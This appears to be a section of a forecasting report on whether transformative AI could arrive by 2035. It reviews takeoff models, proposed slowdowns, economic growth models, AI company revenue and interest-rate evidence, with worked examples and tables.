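The oldest criticism concerns the shape of the curves. A computational physicist reviewed the code of the AI Futures Project's previous model, described in *Timelines Forecast* (2025). In one version, the time horizon took 4.5 months to double at first, and each later doubling took 10% less time. The time for *n* doublings is then 4.5 × (1 − 0.9^*n*) / 0.1 months, which stays below 45 months however large *n* becomes. The horizon therefore reached infinity in under four years, whether it started at 15 minutes or at a nanosecond. The physicist also objected that the forecasters had offered little evidence for the 10% figure and had not allowed for uncertainty in it.

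The forecasters revised that model after the criticism and replaced it in December 2025. The new version took better account of diminishing returns and the need for experiments, which helped make the expected date of full coding automation several years later. But the forecast still depended on how the time horizon was assumed to grow. With Kokotajlo's inputs at the time, an AC arrived in 2034 if the horizon kept doubling at a constant rate, five years later than if the doublings got faster. Using uplift instead of time horizons makes the forecast less sensitive to this assumption, which is a good reason to prefer uplift.

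Experiments may also slow the loop more than the current model assumes. METR saw no major bottleneck within the next year, but that is weak evidence about 2030, when AI researchers might far outnumber the experiments that a company can run. Lifland expects companies with so much AI labour to switch to research that needs fewer experiments. They would have a strong incentive to switch, but nobody knows how much useful research of that kind there is.

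Naam, in *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, thinks the loop is far too weak to sustain itself and estimates that it would have to be five to ten times stronger. He expects AI to improve itself without human help eventually, but doubts that this would lead to runaway progress without a major conceptual breakthrough. He points out that, without human help, OpenAI's models complete only 86% of research tasks that would take a person less than 15 minutes. He also cites an Anthropic graph in which AI collaborates on or leads more than 90% of research tasks but completes none autonomously.

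These figures are consistent with AI being a very useful assistant. They make a fully automated laboratory in early 2027 hard to believe, because fully automated research requires AI to complete long chains of tasks without help. They are weaker evidence about the 2030s, since the share of tasks that AI completes alone could rise quickly from zero. Naam wrote in September, before METR's assessment, and acknowledged that forecasters had repeatedly underestimated AI. Even in his view, AI would improve very rapidly compared with almost any other technology, which could be enough to reach some of the thresholds by 2035.

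Another problem is that much of the November update depends on METR's assessment, which Anthropic heavily redacted. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) quotes a sceptic who thinks the document "is missing too much" and reports that Cotra, who is far more worried, also wants much more concrete evidence. The article adds that the people issuing these warnings belong to a small circle, which makes them more likely to share the same mistakes.

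If the pace has risen by only 40%, as METR found when it included other companies' models, and AI accounts for the same 80% of the rise, then AI has sped up progress by a factor of about 1.3. A filter set to 1.3 would keep different histories and probably give dates later than February 2027. The case for SAR in 2027 therefore depends heavily on the higher estimate, although the August forecasts, which did not use that estimate, already had medians for an AC between 2027 and 2030.

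Mowshowitz, who blogs as thezvi, accepts that forecasts should move earlier but thinks some people are overreacting. He gives SAR in 2027 somewhat less than even odds and would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028. He adds that when growth feeds on itself, a small error in the rate of acceleration can change the date greatly. This is a good argument against treating 2027 as the default. But the difference between his forecast and the AI Futures Project's is small compared with the nine years left before the end of 2035.

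### Seven routes to TAI by 2035

TAI by 2035 doesn't require an intelligence explosion in 2027. Convergence Analysis, which set the 2035 horizon for short timelines, asks how fast the feedback loop is, how long it lasts, how soon it starts and how far away TAI is. A slow loop can be enough if TAI is close, but if TAI is far away, the loop must be very strong or last very long.

In an invented example, progress continues at its old pace except during a period of feedback. The table shows how much progress would occur from the start of 2027 to the end of 2035, measured in years of progress at the old pace.

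| Pace during feedback | Feedback starts | Feedback lasts | Total progress by the end of 2035 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | – | – | 9 years |
| 1.5 times the old pace | Start of 2028 | 3 years | 10.5 years |
| 3 times | Start of 2028 | 3 years | 15 years |
| 3 times | Start of 2033 | 3 years | 15 years |
| 3 times | Start of 2028 | 8 years | 25 years |

If TAI is 12 years away at the old pace, three years at triple that pace are enough to bring it by the end of 2035, but three years at 1.5 times the old pace are not. The fast period can start in 2028 or 2033 without changing this result, as long as it finishes by the end of 2035. The starting date matters much more if the feedback persists.

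Convergence Analysis distinguishes between direct feedback, in which AI does AI research, and indirect feedback through the wider economy, in which AI earns money that pays for more computing power. It describes seven scenarios:

| Scenario | What happens to compute scaling | What brings TAI by 2035 |
|---|---|---|
| Straight Path | Developers solve each problem as it arises | Scaling alone |
| Rising Tide | A serious bottleneck stops it for a time | Indirect feedback, such as reinvested earnings, removes the bottleneck |
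| New Spark | A serious bottleneck stops it | Automated research keeps progress going at its current rate, and TAI is already near |
| New Engine | A serious bottleneck stops it | Automated research accelerates progress enough to cover a long distance |
| Dual Engine | It continues | Scaling and automated research together |
| Two further scenarios | It is not the main cause | A new approach to building AI that leads to TAI relatively quickly |

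Straight Path and the two scenarios with a new approach do not depend on significant help from automated AI research, so rejecting the AI Futures Project's November forecast is not enough to rule them out. Sceptics argue that each round of improvement could be slow, or that progress could soon plateau. Convergence Analysis replies that automated research could progress fast enough to reach TAI by 2035 even without exponential growth.

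Having several routes is an advantage over the chain of ten conditions whose probabilities Allyn-Feuer and Sanders multiplied together, because a bottleneck on one route need not block the others. But Convergence Analysis does not assign probabilities to its scenarios, and they could all fail for the same reason. For example, if TAI required robots and factories that take decades to build, faster software research might not help enough in any scenario.

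The evidence from 2026 looks most like Dual Engine, since training compute is still growing about fivefold a year and AI also appears to be speeding up research. If limits on money and chip supply slow the growth of compute around 2030, the world could move into New Spark or New Engine. The strength of the feedback would then matter far more, because slower compute growth would compensate less for weak feedback.

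### What a deliberate slowdown would change

Companies and governments can also choose to slow AI down. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes measures that Anthropic was taking and others that Amodei wanted governments to require. Anthropic had delayed pretraining, the first and largest phase of training, for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. The passage quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) gives better security for the model's weights and better alignment as the reasons. It describes the delay as very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart.

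The effect on the arrival date looks much smaller. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) reports that the group's model estimates a median delay of two to three days to dangerous capabilities, which he thinks is slightly too low. Anthropic's researchers keep working during the six weeks, and the later training run can use what they learn. The delay can still affect Anthropic's position relative to its competitors, so Amodei's description and the simulated result are compatible.

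Amodei's other proposal is a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before a company may use a significantly more capable model to improve future models. Anthropic will try a wait of 14 days. According to Lifland, a 14-day wait throughout the takeoff would delay SAR by about two weeks and TED-AI by about four. The longer wait would delay SAR by about two months and TED-AI by about three and a half to five months, on the generous assumption that it starts in January 2027 and applies to every small improvement in a model.

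Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, ran the group's takeoff model separately and found that a 60-day wait would delay superintelligence by 126 days and a 14-day wait by 37 days. The effects are modest because researchers can keep using the previous AI model, which is only slightly worse. Amodei had hoped that pacing could gain a year or two. Because both analyses rely on the same takeoff model, they support each other less than they seem to.

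Delays of a few months hardly affect a 2035 forecast. If a forecaster gives TAI a 5% chance of arriving in each year around 2035, a five-month delay would lower the chance of arrival by the end of 2035 by about two percentage points. The difference would be even smaller for a forecaster who expects TAI in 2027.

A much longer slowdown could delay superintelligence past 2035. Axios' *First look* (2026) describes a proposal by the AI Futures Project to delay it until 2040. Lifland thinks it would take many years to make the risk very small, and that this probably requires an agreement with China because the American lead is far too short. Even if such a plan succeeded, less capable AI could still meet some definitions of TAI before 2035, depending on how much automation of research and ordinary work the agreement allowed.

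## Economic models of how AI could raise growth

Even if a company had AI that outperformed every human researcher, world output could still grow by 3% a year. AI meets the growth threshold only if the rest of the economy responds, and economists disagree about how strongly and quickly it would. In some models, growth passes 20% a year once AI can do about 30% of all work, while in others, AI that does all office work for free makes the economy only about a fifth larger.

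### Ten thousand years of growth

The historical argument for explosive growth is that growth has sped up before. Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, uses estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE, which show annual growth first passing 0.03% around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. The first tenfold increase took more than six thousand years and the second about five hundred, so if the pattern continued, growth would reach 30% within decades. Davidson's colleague David Roodman fitted a model to this history. Its median date for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065.

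By contrast, American income per person has grown by about 2% a year for the past 150 years. Conversable Economist's *Growth effects of AI modest for a decade or two at least* (2026) summarises an article by the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who notes that electricity, antibiotics and the internet did not change that rate. Growth also did not speed up after the early 1970s, even though a desktop computer now has roughly 100 million times the power of the best machines of that time.

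Davidson explains both patterns by what people did with extra output. For most of history, more food meant more people, who had more ideas, which raised output again. Around 1880, this feedback loop ended because people in the richest countries began having fewer children as they grew richer. AI that could replace workers would restore the loop, because a society could use extra output to build more AI workers.

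There is some evidence for the loop. The economist Michael Kremer compared five regions that were long isolated from one another and found that those with more people in 10,000 BCE had more advanced technology in 1500. But most research on very long-run growth emphasises a single shift around the industrial revolution rather than a smooth acceleration, and the ancient figures are highly uncertain. Roodman's model also underestimates growth during the industrial revolution and overestimates it since 1960. The history is a good reason not to rule out another acceleration, which is how Karnofsky used it, but it is a poor basis for predicting when one would happen.

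### Why replacing labour changes the result

A standard production function shows the mechanism:

*Y* = *A* × *K*^0.3 × *L*^0.7

*Y* is output, *K* is capital such as machines and buildings, *L* is labour, and *A* is the level of technology. If the economy doubles its machines but keeps the same number of workers, output rises by only 23% (2^0.3), because there are too few people to use the new machines. Investment alone therefore cannot sustain growth. If technology improves by 1.4% a year, output per worker eventually grows by a steady 2% a year, because better technology raises output directly and also allows the economy to build more machines.

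Research improves technology, but it gets harder as technology advances. *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) uses an estimate that doubling research effort eventually raises *A* by about 25% (2^0.32). The table applies this to an economy that doubles its research effort and every other input it can buy.

| What the economy can buy more of | Output after doubling | Time for the next doubling |
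|---|---|---|
| Machines | 1.54 times | 30% longer |
| Machines and AI workers | 2.5 times | 20% shorter |

In the first row, doubling the inputs less than doubles output, so it takes longer to save enough for the next doubling of inputs. In the second row, output more than doubles, and each doubling of inputs takes less time than the last.

Acceleration can still take a long time, and how long depends heavily on how fast the economy can add AI workers and machines at the start. In an invented example, the first doubling of these inputs takes ten years, so output initially grows by 9.6% a year. Later doublings take 8, 6.4 and 5.1 years, and growth passes 30% only after 34 years. If the first doubling takes five years instead, growth passes 30% after nine years.

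Erdil and Besiroglu also show that growth could reach 30% a year without any improvement in technology if AI workers were cheap enough. They put the cost of an AI worker at $15,000, based on 2023 chip prices and a rough estimate of the brain's computing power. At that price, each dollar invested in the best mix of AI workers and machines would yield about $1.50 of output a year. An economy that reinvests 20% of its output would then grow by 0.2 × 1.5, or 30% a year.

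This result is sensitive to its assumptions. If the brain does ten times as much computation as Erdil and Besiroglu assumed, an AI worker costs $150,000 and growth falls to about 6%. Cheaper chips could make up for that in about eight years if the price of computing keeps halving every two and a half years, the rate they cite. Robots are a bigger problem because the calculation covers only computing. Industrial robots cost roughly $100,000 each, and if every AI worker needed one, growth would be about 7%. Chips and robots also wear out, and if the economy lost 30% of them each year, it would have to reinvest about 40% of its output to keep growing at 30%.

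### Nine objections and their weights

Erdil and Besiroglu consider nine reasons why AI that can do most or all work might not bring explosive growth this century. For each reason, they give a range for the probability that it would prevent such growth.

| Objection | Chance of blocking | Their main reply |
|---|---|---|
| Regulation holds AI back | 10–33% | Countries would have strong reasons to opt out |
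| Land, energy or capital runs short | 10–33% | Land and energy use could grow about a hundredfold |
| Automation takes decades | 10–33% | Growth would then come late, but fast |
| AI is too unreliable or unsafe to use widely | 10–33% | People would have to keep a large share of tasks |
| Official statistics miss the growth | 10–33% | Past estimates of output show little systematic error |
| Research becomes too hard | 1–10% | More AI workers raise output even without new ideas |
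| People prefer human-made goods and services | 1–10% | This probably protects only 5–10% of tasks |
| Earlier technologies did not speed up growth | 1–10% | None of them could replace labour in general |
| Physics limits output | 1–10% | The economy is still far from those limits |

If the objections were independent, and each of the first five had a 20% chance of blocking explosive growth and each of the others 5%, the chance that none of the nine would block it would be 27%. Erdil and Besiroglu think the objections tend to hold or fail together. For example, if intelligence is very good at getting round obstacles, it will get round several of them. They therefore consider explosive growth this century "about as likely as not" (33–66%) if AGI arrives this century. Davidson gave a more than one-in-three chance that AI able to replace workers would cause explosive growth. Without assuming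 such AI, he put the chance of explosive growth above 10%, and he thought economic trends in 2021 pointed against it happening within twenty years.

These weights are for the whole century, and several of the objections are much stronger for 2035. Regulation that delayed AI by ten years would hardly affect a forecast for 2100 but could easily decide one for 2035. Erdil and Besiroglu think the transition to full automation could take 30 to 40 years at the slowest, which would be well before 2100 but too late for 2035.

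### Epoch AI's GATE model

Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025) combines the compute models with growth theory. In GATE, investment pays for chips and research into better hardware and algorithms. The compute used for training determines which tasks AI can do, and the remaining compute runs "digital workers" that do those tasks alongside people. Part of the resulting output is reinvested in AI.

Potlogea and Ho (2025), in *AI and explosive growth redux*, report that growth can exceed 20% a year when AI can do 30% of tasks, and can exceed 30% a year when it can do 50–70%. They also tested a version of the model with three obstacles: developers capture only part of the value of their research, investors doubt that full automation is possible, and displaced workers do not move to other tasks. With these obstacles, growth was 12% when AI could do 40% of tasks, but it still became explosive around full automation.

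The model's dates are much less credible. With its default settings, world output grows by 23% in 2027, which Potlogea and Ho consider extremely unlikely. One reason is that a hypothetical planner makes all investment decisions for society's benefit and would have spent $25 trillion on AI in 2025. Actual investment in AI chips and data centres is only approaching $1 trillion in 2026. The three obstacles do not account for the difference, since uncertainty and uncaptured value together cut initial AI investment only from 24% of world output to 15%.

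*GATE* (2025) lists omissions from its model that could raise or lower the results. The model leaves out technological progress outside AI, which probably makes its growth estimates too low. It also treats manual and cognitive tasks alike, so in the model, software can eventually do a plumber's job without a robot. This makes the model more useful for showing how growth might respond to automation than for predicting when automation will happen.

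Another model gives lower growth even with full automation. *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025), a collection of economic forecasts, describes simulations by Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh in which full automation within 20 years raises growth to about 18% a year. If full automation takes five years, output doubles every four years, which is growth of about 19% a year. That would transform most people's lives but would not count as explosive growth.

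### Weak links

The main argument against explosive growth is that an economy needs many different kinds of work, and the slowest can hold back the rest. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily more of one task can make up for a shortage of another. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and output stays limited even if some tasks can be done in unlimited amounts.

In an invented example, building houses takes two tasks. Design accounts for 20% of the cost and construction for 80%, and σ is 0.5. Output is then

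houses = 1 / (0.2/*design* + 0.8/*construction*)

where each task starts at 1. If AI makes design ten times as productive, the number of houses rises by 22%. If design becomes free and unlimited, it rises by 25%, because builders still have to put up every house. If all the designers also became builders, and were just as good at it, the gain would be 56%.

The general formula for making a share *s* of the economy free, while the output of all other tasks stays the same, is:

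new output / old output = (1 / (1 − *s*))^(σ/(1 − σ))

Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, apply it to software, which makes up about 2% of American output. With σ at 0.5, free and unlimited software would raise output by only about 2%. If AI did half of all human work at no cost, and that work made up a third of the economy, output would grow by about 19% in total with σ at 0.3, their preferred value. With σ at 0.75, it would more than triple.

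Much of the disagreement with GATE comes from the value of σ and the assumption about what happens to displaced workers. If people and equipment can move freely to the remaining tasks, the exponent in the formula becomes 1/(1 − σ). The table gives the size of the economy after automation as a multiple of its size before, for Jones and Tonetti's σ and for a value close to GATE's default.

| Share of the economy that becomes free | σ = 0.3, nobody moves | σ = 0.3, free movement | σ = 0.6, nobody moves | σ = 0.6, free movement |
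|---|---|---|---|---|
| One third | 1.2 | 1.8 | 1.8 | 2.8 |
| Half | 1.3 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 5.7 |
| Nine tenths | 2.7 | 27 | 32 | 316 |

Growth of 30% a year for a decade multiplies output by nearly 14. Only the last row reaches that, and even there the low-σ case falls short if workers don't move. Most of the gains come from automating the last tasks. With σ at 0.5 and workers free to move, automating the first 5% of tasks raises output by 11%, while going from 90% to 95% quadruples it. Slow growth during the early stages of automation is therefore weak evidence against explosive growth later.

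Nobody has directly measured σ between tasks. Erdil and Besiroglu cite estimates of 0.45 to 0.87 for substitution between capital and labour in the United States. Those estimates may be too high for tasks, because when firms buy machines to replace workers, capital and labour look more interchangeable even if the tasks are not.

### Jones and Tonetti's forecasts

Jones and Tonetti also estimate that if American businesses had stopped automating new tasks in 1950 but kept improving the machines they had, the United States would have lost at least 87% of its productivity growth up to 2023. With σ at 0.1, the estimate is 57%. Growth came mainly from automating more tasks, because machines improve faster than people do.

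The researchers asked ChatGPT's Deep Research tool when businesses had automated each task, a step they call a "heroic measurement". The results depend heavily on these dates. Their main estimate is that machines have improved at least 3.6 percentage points a year faster than workers, but if automation was only half as fast as the tool reported, the estimate falls to 0.1 points. An earlier version of the work attributed about half of growth to automation, according to Markus' Academy's *Past Automation and Future AI* (2026).

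Their simulation includes the same feedback as the explosive models, with automation also speeding up research. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5% by 2075. *Why Economists and AI optimists talk past each other* (2026) cites a figure from the paper of about 4% more output by 2040. In a faster scenario, machines across the whole economy improve as quickly as they have in the computer industry. Growth then passes 6% by 2030, and incomes become infinite around 2060, so in practice the model stops working before then.

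Bayesian Investor's *Weak links and limits to economic growth* (2026) objects that even this scenario is too slow. The scenario has growth of 13% in 2040, whereas the blogger expects faster automation to raise it to at least 30% by then. This is a fair criticism for office work, where AI has improved much faster than past automation would suggest. It is less convincing for nursing or electrical wiring, which Jones and Tonetti expect people to keep doing for decades.

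### Acemoglu's estimate from 2024

Sceptics often cite a much lower estimate by Daron Acemoglu, an economist at MIT. His 2024 paper *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* assumed that AI could affect about 20% of the work in the American economy, and that companies could profitably use it for about 23% of that work within ten years. AI would therefore change 4.6% of tasks (0.20 × 0.23). With average cost savings of about 14% on those tasks, productivity would rise by about 0.7% over the decade (0.046 × 0.14), or less than 0.1 percentage points a year. Acemoglu's estimate for GDP is higher because companies would also invest more, but Potlogea and Ho put it at under 2% over ten years.

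The arithmetic is sound for a technology with limited reach. The weakness is the 4.6%, which Acemoglu took from studies of earlier AI systems, treating their reach as nearly fixed. He also left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up science. Philippe Aghion and Simon Bunel questioned some of his data choices in the same year and calculated a gain of 0.7 percentage points a year, according to Jones and Tonetti. The agents of 2026 can do far more than the systems behind the 4.6%. If companies used AI profitably for 30% of tasks and saved 30% on each, Acemoglu's method would give a gain of 9% over a decade, or about 0.9 percentage points a year. This would be large for one technology but far below explosive growth.

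### What the assumptions imply for 2035

**Substitutability.** If AI takes over a third of the economy between 2030 and 2035, all of it office work, annual growth rises by about 3.5 percentage points in the most pessimistic case in the table above and by about 22 in the most optimistic. The optimistic figure is similar to GATE's result for the same amount of automation. Even then, growth would be slightly below 30%, so explosive growth by 2035 probably requires AI to do much of the world's physical work as well, or to speed up technological progress throughout the economy.

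**Physical work.** To automate most physical work by the end of 2035, the number of robots would have to grow extremely fast. Suppose, for illustration, that the world has a million robots at the end of 2030, each able to replace one worker, and needs a billion. If the number doubles every year, it reaches a billion at the end of 2040. To get there by the end of 2035, it would have to quadruple every year. Fewer robots would be needed if they worked day and night, but with yearly doubling, even a tenfold reduction would save only about three years.

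China's economy has sustained growth of about 10% a year and briefly reached about 15%, partly by copying technology from elsewhere. Erdil and Besiroglu think AI could help the world grow twice as fast as that peak, at about 30% a year. That may be possible eventually, but the first new factories and power stations will depend on existing suppliers and building crews. If capital can grow by only 15% a year in the early 2030s, world growth is unlikely to reach 30% by 2035.

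**Regulation.** Britain banned the export of textile machinery and the emigration of skilled workers during the industrial revolution, but smugglers got both out of the country, and Parliament had repealed the bans by the 1840s. Erdil and Besiroglu take this as evidence that countries can't hold back a very valuable technology for long. But the bans lasted for decades, and even a few years of licensing rules for AI doctors or self-driving lorries could delay explosive growth until after 2035.

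The next table compares what the models imply for that year.

| Model | Growth by 2035 |
|---|---|
| Roodman's long-run trend | Slightly more than a 10% chance that explosive growth has begun |
| Davidson | Explosive growth unlikely this soon |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | No date; explosive growth possible only if near-full automation comes first |
| Epoch AI's GATE, default settings | Explosive, but with dates its authors reject |
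| GATE with three obstacles | About 12% if AI can do 40% of tasks by then |
| Korinek and Suh, full automation in five years | About 19% |
| Jones and Tonetti, historical pattern | Little above 2% |
| Jones and Tonetti, computer-industry pace | Between 6% and 13% |
| Acemoglu | Less than 0.1 points a year of extra productivity growth |

Roodman's figure deserves little weight, because his model assumes that higher output still leads to more workers, which has not been true since about 1880. The dates from GATE's default settings are already proving wrong, because actual investment is a small fraction of the amount in the model. In the remaining models, growth of 30% by 2035 is unlikely unless AI can do nearly all work, including physical work, by the early 2030s. Growth of 5% to 15% would need much less, and widespread automation of office work might be enough if displaced workers found other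 jobs quickly.

AI could have very large effects even if growth stayed low. Conversable Economist suggests that AI-based medical research might give people alive today several more decades of healthy life, and that this could matter more than extra output. Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, points out that weak links may delay AI's benefits but bring some of its dangers sooner. Raising output greatly requires improving almost every link, whereas an attacker with a powerful AI might do great damage by breaking just one, such as the financial system.

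## Economic data and asset prices so far

If AI were already transforming the economy, output per worker would probably be growing unusually fast, and it isn't. The US economy grew by about 1.1% in the third quarter of 2026, an annual rate of 4.3%, according to the government's revised estimate of November, but quarterly figures vary a lot. For the whole year, the International Monetary Fund (IMF) expects growth of 2.3% in the United States and 3.1% worldwide, compared with 3.5% worldwide in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *IMF says AI investment propping up global growth* (2026). Output per hour in American businesses outside farming was 2.1% higher than a year earlier, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which is at the low end of its range over the past two years.

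### Growth from building AI

Almost all the effect of AI on output that economists can measure so far comes from building it. This spending raises output while it is happening, even if nobody ever uses the finished data centres. Using AI raises output only if people and companies get more done with it.

American companies spend about $840 billion a year, or 2.5% of GDP, on data centres and the equipment inside them. In *The AI Boom's Two Engines* (2026), the Harvard economist Jason Furman used the Federal Reserve's model of the economy to estimate what would have happened if this spending had stayed on its 2015–2022 trend. He found that by the third quarter of 2026 spending was above that trend by 1.3% of GDP, but about three-quarters of the extra money went on imports, which add to output in other countries. The extra spending had therefore raised American GDP by only about 0.3%. Adding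 the rise in share prices, which leads households to spend more, brings the effect to 0.6%. These are cumulative effects since mid-2024, so the effect on annual growth is smaller.

Other calculations make AI look much more important to growth. Lichtenberg (2025), in *Without data centers, GDP growth was 0.1%*, reports Furman's earlier finding that the US economy would barely have grown in the first half of 2025 without investment in data centres and information technology. This calculation assumes that nothing would have replaced that investment. Hindustan Times' *AI Is Distorting Practically Everything About the Economy* cites an estimate that computer spending contributed 1.7 percentage points of the 2% growth in the first quarter of 2026, but only 0.4 points after subtracting imports.

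The boom could continue for years. Brookings' *The $10 trillion question* (2026) describes a projection of $10.3 trillion in spending from 2025 to 2032, an average of 3.63% of American GDP a year. Even if data-centre spending kept rising by half a percent of GDP each year, Furman's model would put GDP only about 0.7% higher at the end of 2028, far too little to bring growth near 30%.

### Growth from using AI

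Survey estimates of how many businesses use AI vary widely. American Action Forum's *Business Use of Artificial Intelligence* summarises a survey of nearly 6,000 senior executives in four countries, in which 69% of businesses reported using AI. Allen (2026), in *Monitoring AI Adoption in the U.S. Economy*, uses Census Bureau data to report that about 18% of American firms used it at the end of 2025. A corner shop and a large bank each count as one firm in the Census figure, which probably explains part of the gap.

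Baslandze, Edwards and colleagues (2026) surveyed American executives for *AI, Productivity, and Work* and found that adoption of AI was widespread but shallow. The executives believed that AI had made their firms more productive, but the measured gains were smaller than they perceived. Rinehart (2026) told a Senate committee that savings on individual tasks do not automatically raise a firm's productivity, because the firm also has to make other investments to benefit from them.

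*Artificial Intelligence and the U.S. Economy* (Carollo, Crane and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Federal Reserve staff, finds that AI has had small effects on productivity and small, mixed effects on jobs. American productivity growth picked up in recent years, but mostly for reasons that predate generative AI. CSIS's *America’s Unproven Productivity Boom, and the Cost of Misreading the Data* reaches a similar conclusion after adjusting for how intensively firms were using their existing workers and equipment. Imas disagrees in *What is the impact of AI on productivity?*, interpreting a large upward revision to the data in March 2026 as a sign of gains from AI.

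The sceptics have the better case for now, because the latest annual figure is 2.1%, down from the roughly 2.5% that started the argument. But the two sides differ by only a few tenths of a percentage point, and Carollo and colleagues themselves think AI is likely to have large and lasting effects on productivity later.

### AI companies' revenue

Revenue is growing much faster than productivity. AI companies usually report a run rate, which is recent revenue scaled up to a full year. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) found that the combined run rate of Anthropic and OpenAI tripled in 2024, more than quadrupled in 2025, and then rose from $30 billion to $105 billion by August 2026. *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped* (Ehsan, 2026) reports $81 billion for Anthropic alone in November. OpenAI ended that month at $50 billion, according to *OpenAI Trails Internal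 Targets in Year-End Push to Increase Revenue* (Hindustan Times, 2026). The two figures add up to about $131 billion, more than four times the total at the start of the year, though the companies calculate revenue differently.

Growth has slowed since the summer. The rise from $105 billion to $131 billion in about three months is equivalent to 2.4-fold growth in a year. OpenAI's run rate was flat for two months after a disappointing model release. The Straits Times' *OpenAI Q3 revenue soars nearly 50% to US$10 billion* (2026) puts Anthropic's growth at around 47% in the third quarter, down from more than 140% in the second. Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that its growth rate could decline, according to Cyprus Mail's *AI safety concerns and mounting losses shadow Anthropic’s landmark IPO* (2026). OpenAI's revenue growth also slowed earlier, from more than tenfold in 2023, after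 the launch of ChatGPT, to threefold in 2024.

According to an estimate cited by You and Bye, the whole generative AI market is approaching $200 billion a year. Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers* gives world output in 2025 as $118 trillion, so AI revenue is about 0.17% of it. To reach 10%, or $11.8 trillion, revenue would have to grow 59-fold. If revenue multiplies by *k* each year, this takes ln 59 / ln *k* years. The table starts in August 2026 and holds world output constant.

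| Annual growth in AI revenue | Years to 10% of world output | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | 2.9 | Summer 2029 |
| Threefold | 3.7 | Spring 2030 |
| Twofold | 5.9 | Mid-2032 |
| 1.5-fold | 10.1 | Autumn 2036 |
| 1.25-fold | 18.3 | End of 2044 |

Revenue would have to grow by about 55% a year to reach 10% by the end of 2035. That is far below the current rate, but few large companies have sustained 55% growth for nine years.

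Such growth slows because the easiest customers buy first, the market fills up, competition forces prices down, and data centres take years to build. You and Bye sketch a typical slowdown, from tripling each year to doubling, then to 50% growth, and finally to the 20–30% of a mature technology giant. If each of the first three stages lasts a year and growth then stays at 25%, AI revenue reaches about $7.4 trillion by the end of 2035, or 6% of 2025 world output. Some economists expect a much sharper slowdown. Stephen Brown of the consultancy Capital Economics told CBS News' *Data centers are unpopular — and a powerful motor of economic growth* (2026) that $2 trillion by the early 2030s "seems very unlikely". The example above passes that figure in early 2030.

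Which is more plausible depends on whether new abilities keep opening new markets. You and Bye distinguish revenue growth driven by better models, which can continue as long as the models improve, from growth driven by wider adoption of existing models, which slows after a few years. Coding agents drove much of the growth in 2026, and agents that could do most office work would have a far larger market.

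Revenue is an imperfect measure of AI's contribution to output. GDP counts only the value a company adds, while AI revenue also includes some spending on chips and electricity that GDP already counts as the output of other industries.

### How far growth has to rise

Explosive growth requires world growth to rise from about 3% to 30% a year, a tenfold increase, or about 3.3 doublings. With nine years left until the end of 2035, the growth rate would have to double about every 2.7 years. At that steady pace, it would be 3.9% in 2027, 5% in 2028, 8.3% in 2030 and 13.9% in 2032.

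The IMF forecasts world growth of 3.4% for 2027. It also modelled a scenario with more AI investment and larger, earlier productivity gains than it expects. World GDP in 2029 is only 0.6% higher in this scenario than in the main forecast, or about 0.2 percentage points of extra growth a year, according to a Chinese newspaper report, 中国证券报's *IMF小幅上调全球增长预期 AI投资支撑经济韧性* (2026). Even in this optimistic case, growth is far below the smooth path. Growth could follow a different path, though, because in economic models with weak links, most of the gains come near the end of automation.

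### The interest-rate test

GDP and revenue describe the recent past, while long-term interest rates partly reflect what investors expect. Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023), in *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, argue that investors who expected TAI soon would push up real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates. People have less reason to save if they expect TAI to make them much richer or to kill them, so borrowers would have to offer them more interest.

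A standard equation from economics, with a term added for the risk of extinction, makes this precise:

*r* ≈ ρ + γ*g* + *x*

Here *r* is the real interest rate and ρ is impatience, the extra return people want simply for waiting. *g* is the expected growth in consumption per person, and γ is how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer. *x* is the chance of extinction in a given year.

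Suppose ρ is 1% and γ is 1. With ordinary growth of 2% and no risk of extinction, the interest rate is 3%. If everyone expected consumption to grow by 30% a year, the rate would be 31%. With ordinary growth and a 10% annual chance of extinction, it would be 13%. Actual rates are far below both 13% and 31%, so investors aren't certain that TAI is about to arrive.

It is harder to rule out that investors think TAI is fairly likely. Suppose they see a probability *p* that TAI will make them either very rich or dead before a bond is repaid in *T* years, so that the money is almost worthless to them. They would pay only 1 − *p* times the normal price, which raises the bond's annual yield by −ln(1 − *p*)/*T*.

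| Chance that TAI makes repayment almost worthless | Rise in 10-year yield | Rise in 30-year yield |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.1 points | 0.4 points |
| 20% | 2.2 points | 0.7 points |
| 50% | 6.9 points | 2.3 points |
| 80% | 16.1 points | 5.4 points |

These are the largest rises that each probability could justify through this channel. Explosive growth that begins at the end of 2035 would hardly affect a ten-year bond bought now, because consumption would have only a year to grow before repayment.

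In an earlier forum post, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that 30- to 50-year real interest rates were low and concluded that either TAI was unlikely in that period or markets were badly underestimating it. Based on the table, a 20% chance of TAI would have added less than one percentage point to the 30-year rate, so low rates seem to be good evidence only that investors did not expect TAI with high confidence.

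The yield on 30-year inflation-linked US government bonds has since risen, from roughly 1.5% in early 2023 to about 2.5% in 2025. If expectations of TAI explained the whole increase, investors would have raised their probability of TAI by about a quarter. But there are more ordinary explanations. Business Standard's *Global economy nears limits of resilience as energy squeeze persists* (2026) describes a further surge in bond yields in 2026, which the IMF treated as a warning about government deficits and debt. Furman adds that AI construction pushes up interest rates because it increases demand in an economy that was already at full employment. Rates could therefore rise because of AI even if no investor expected TAI.

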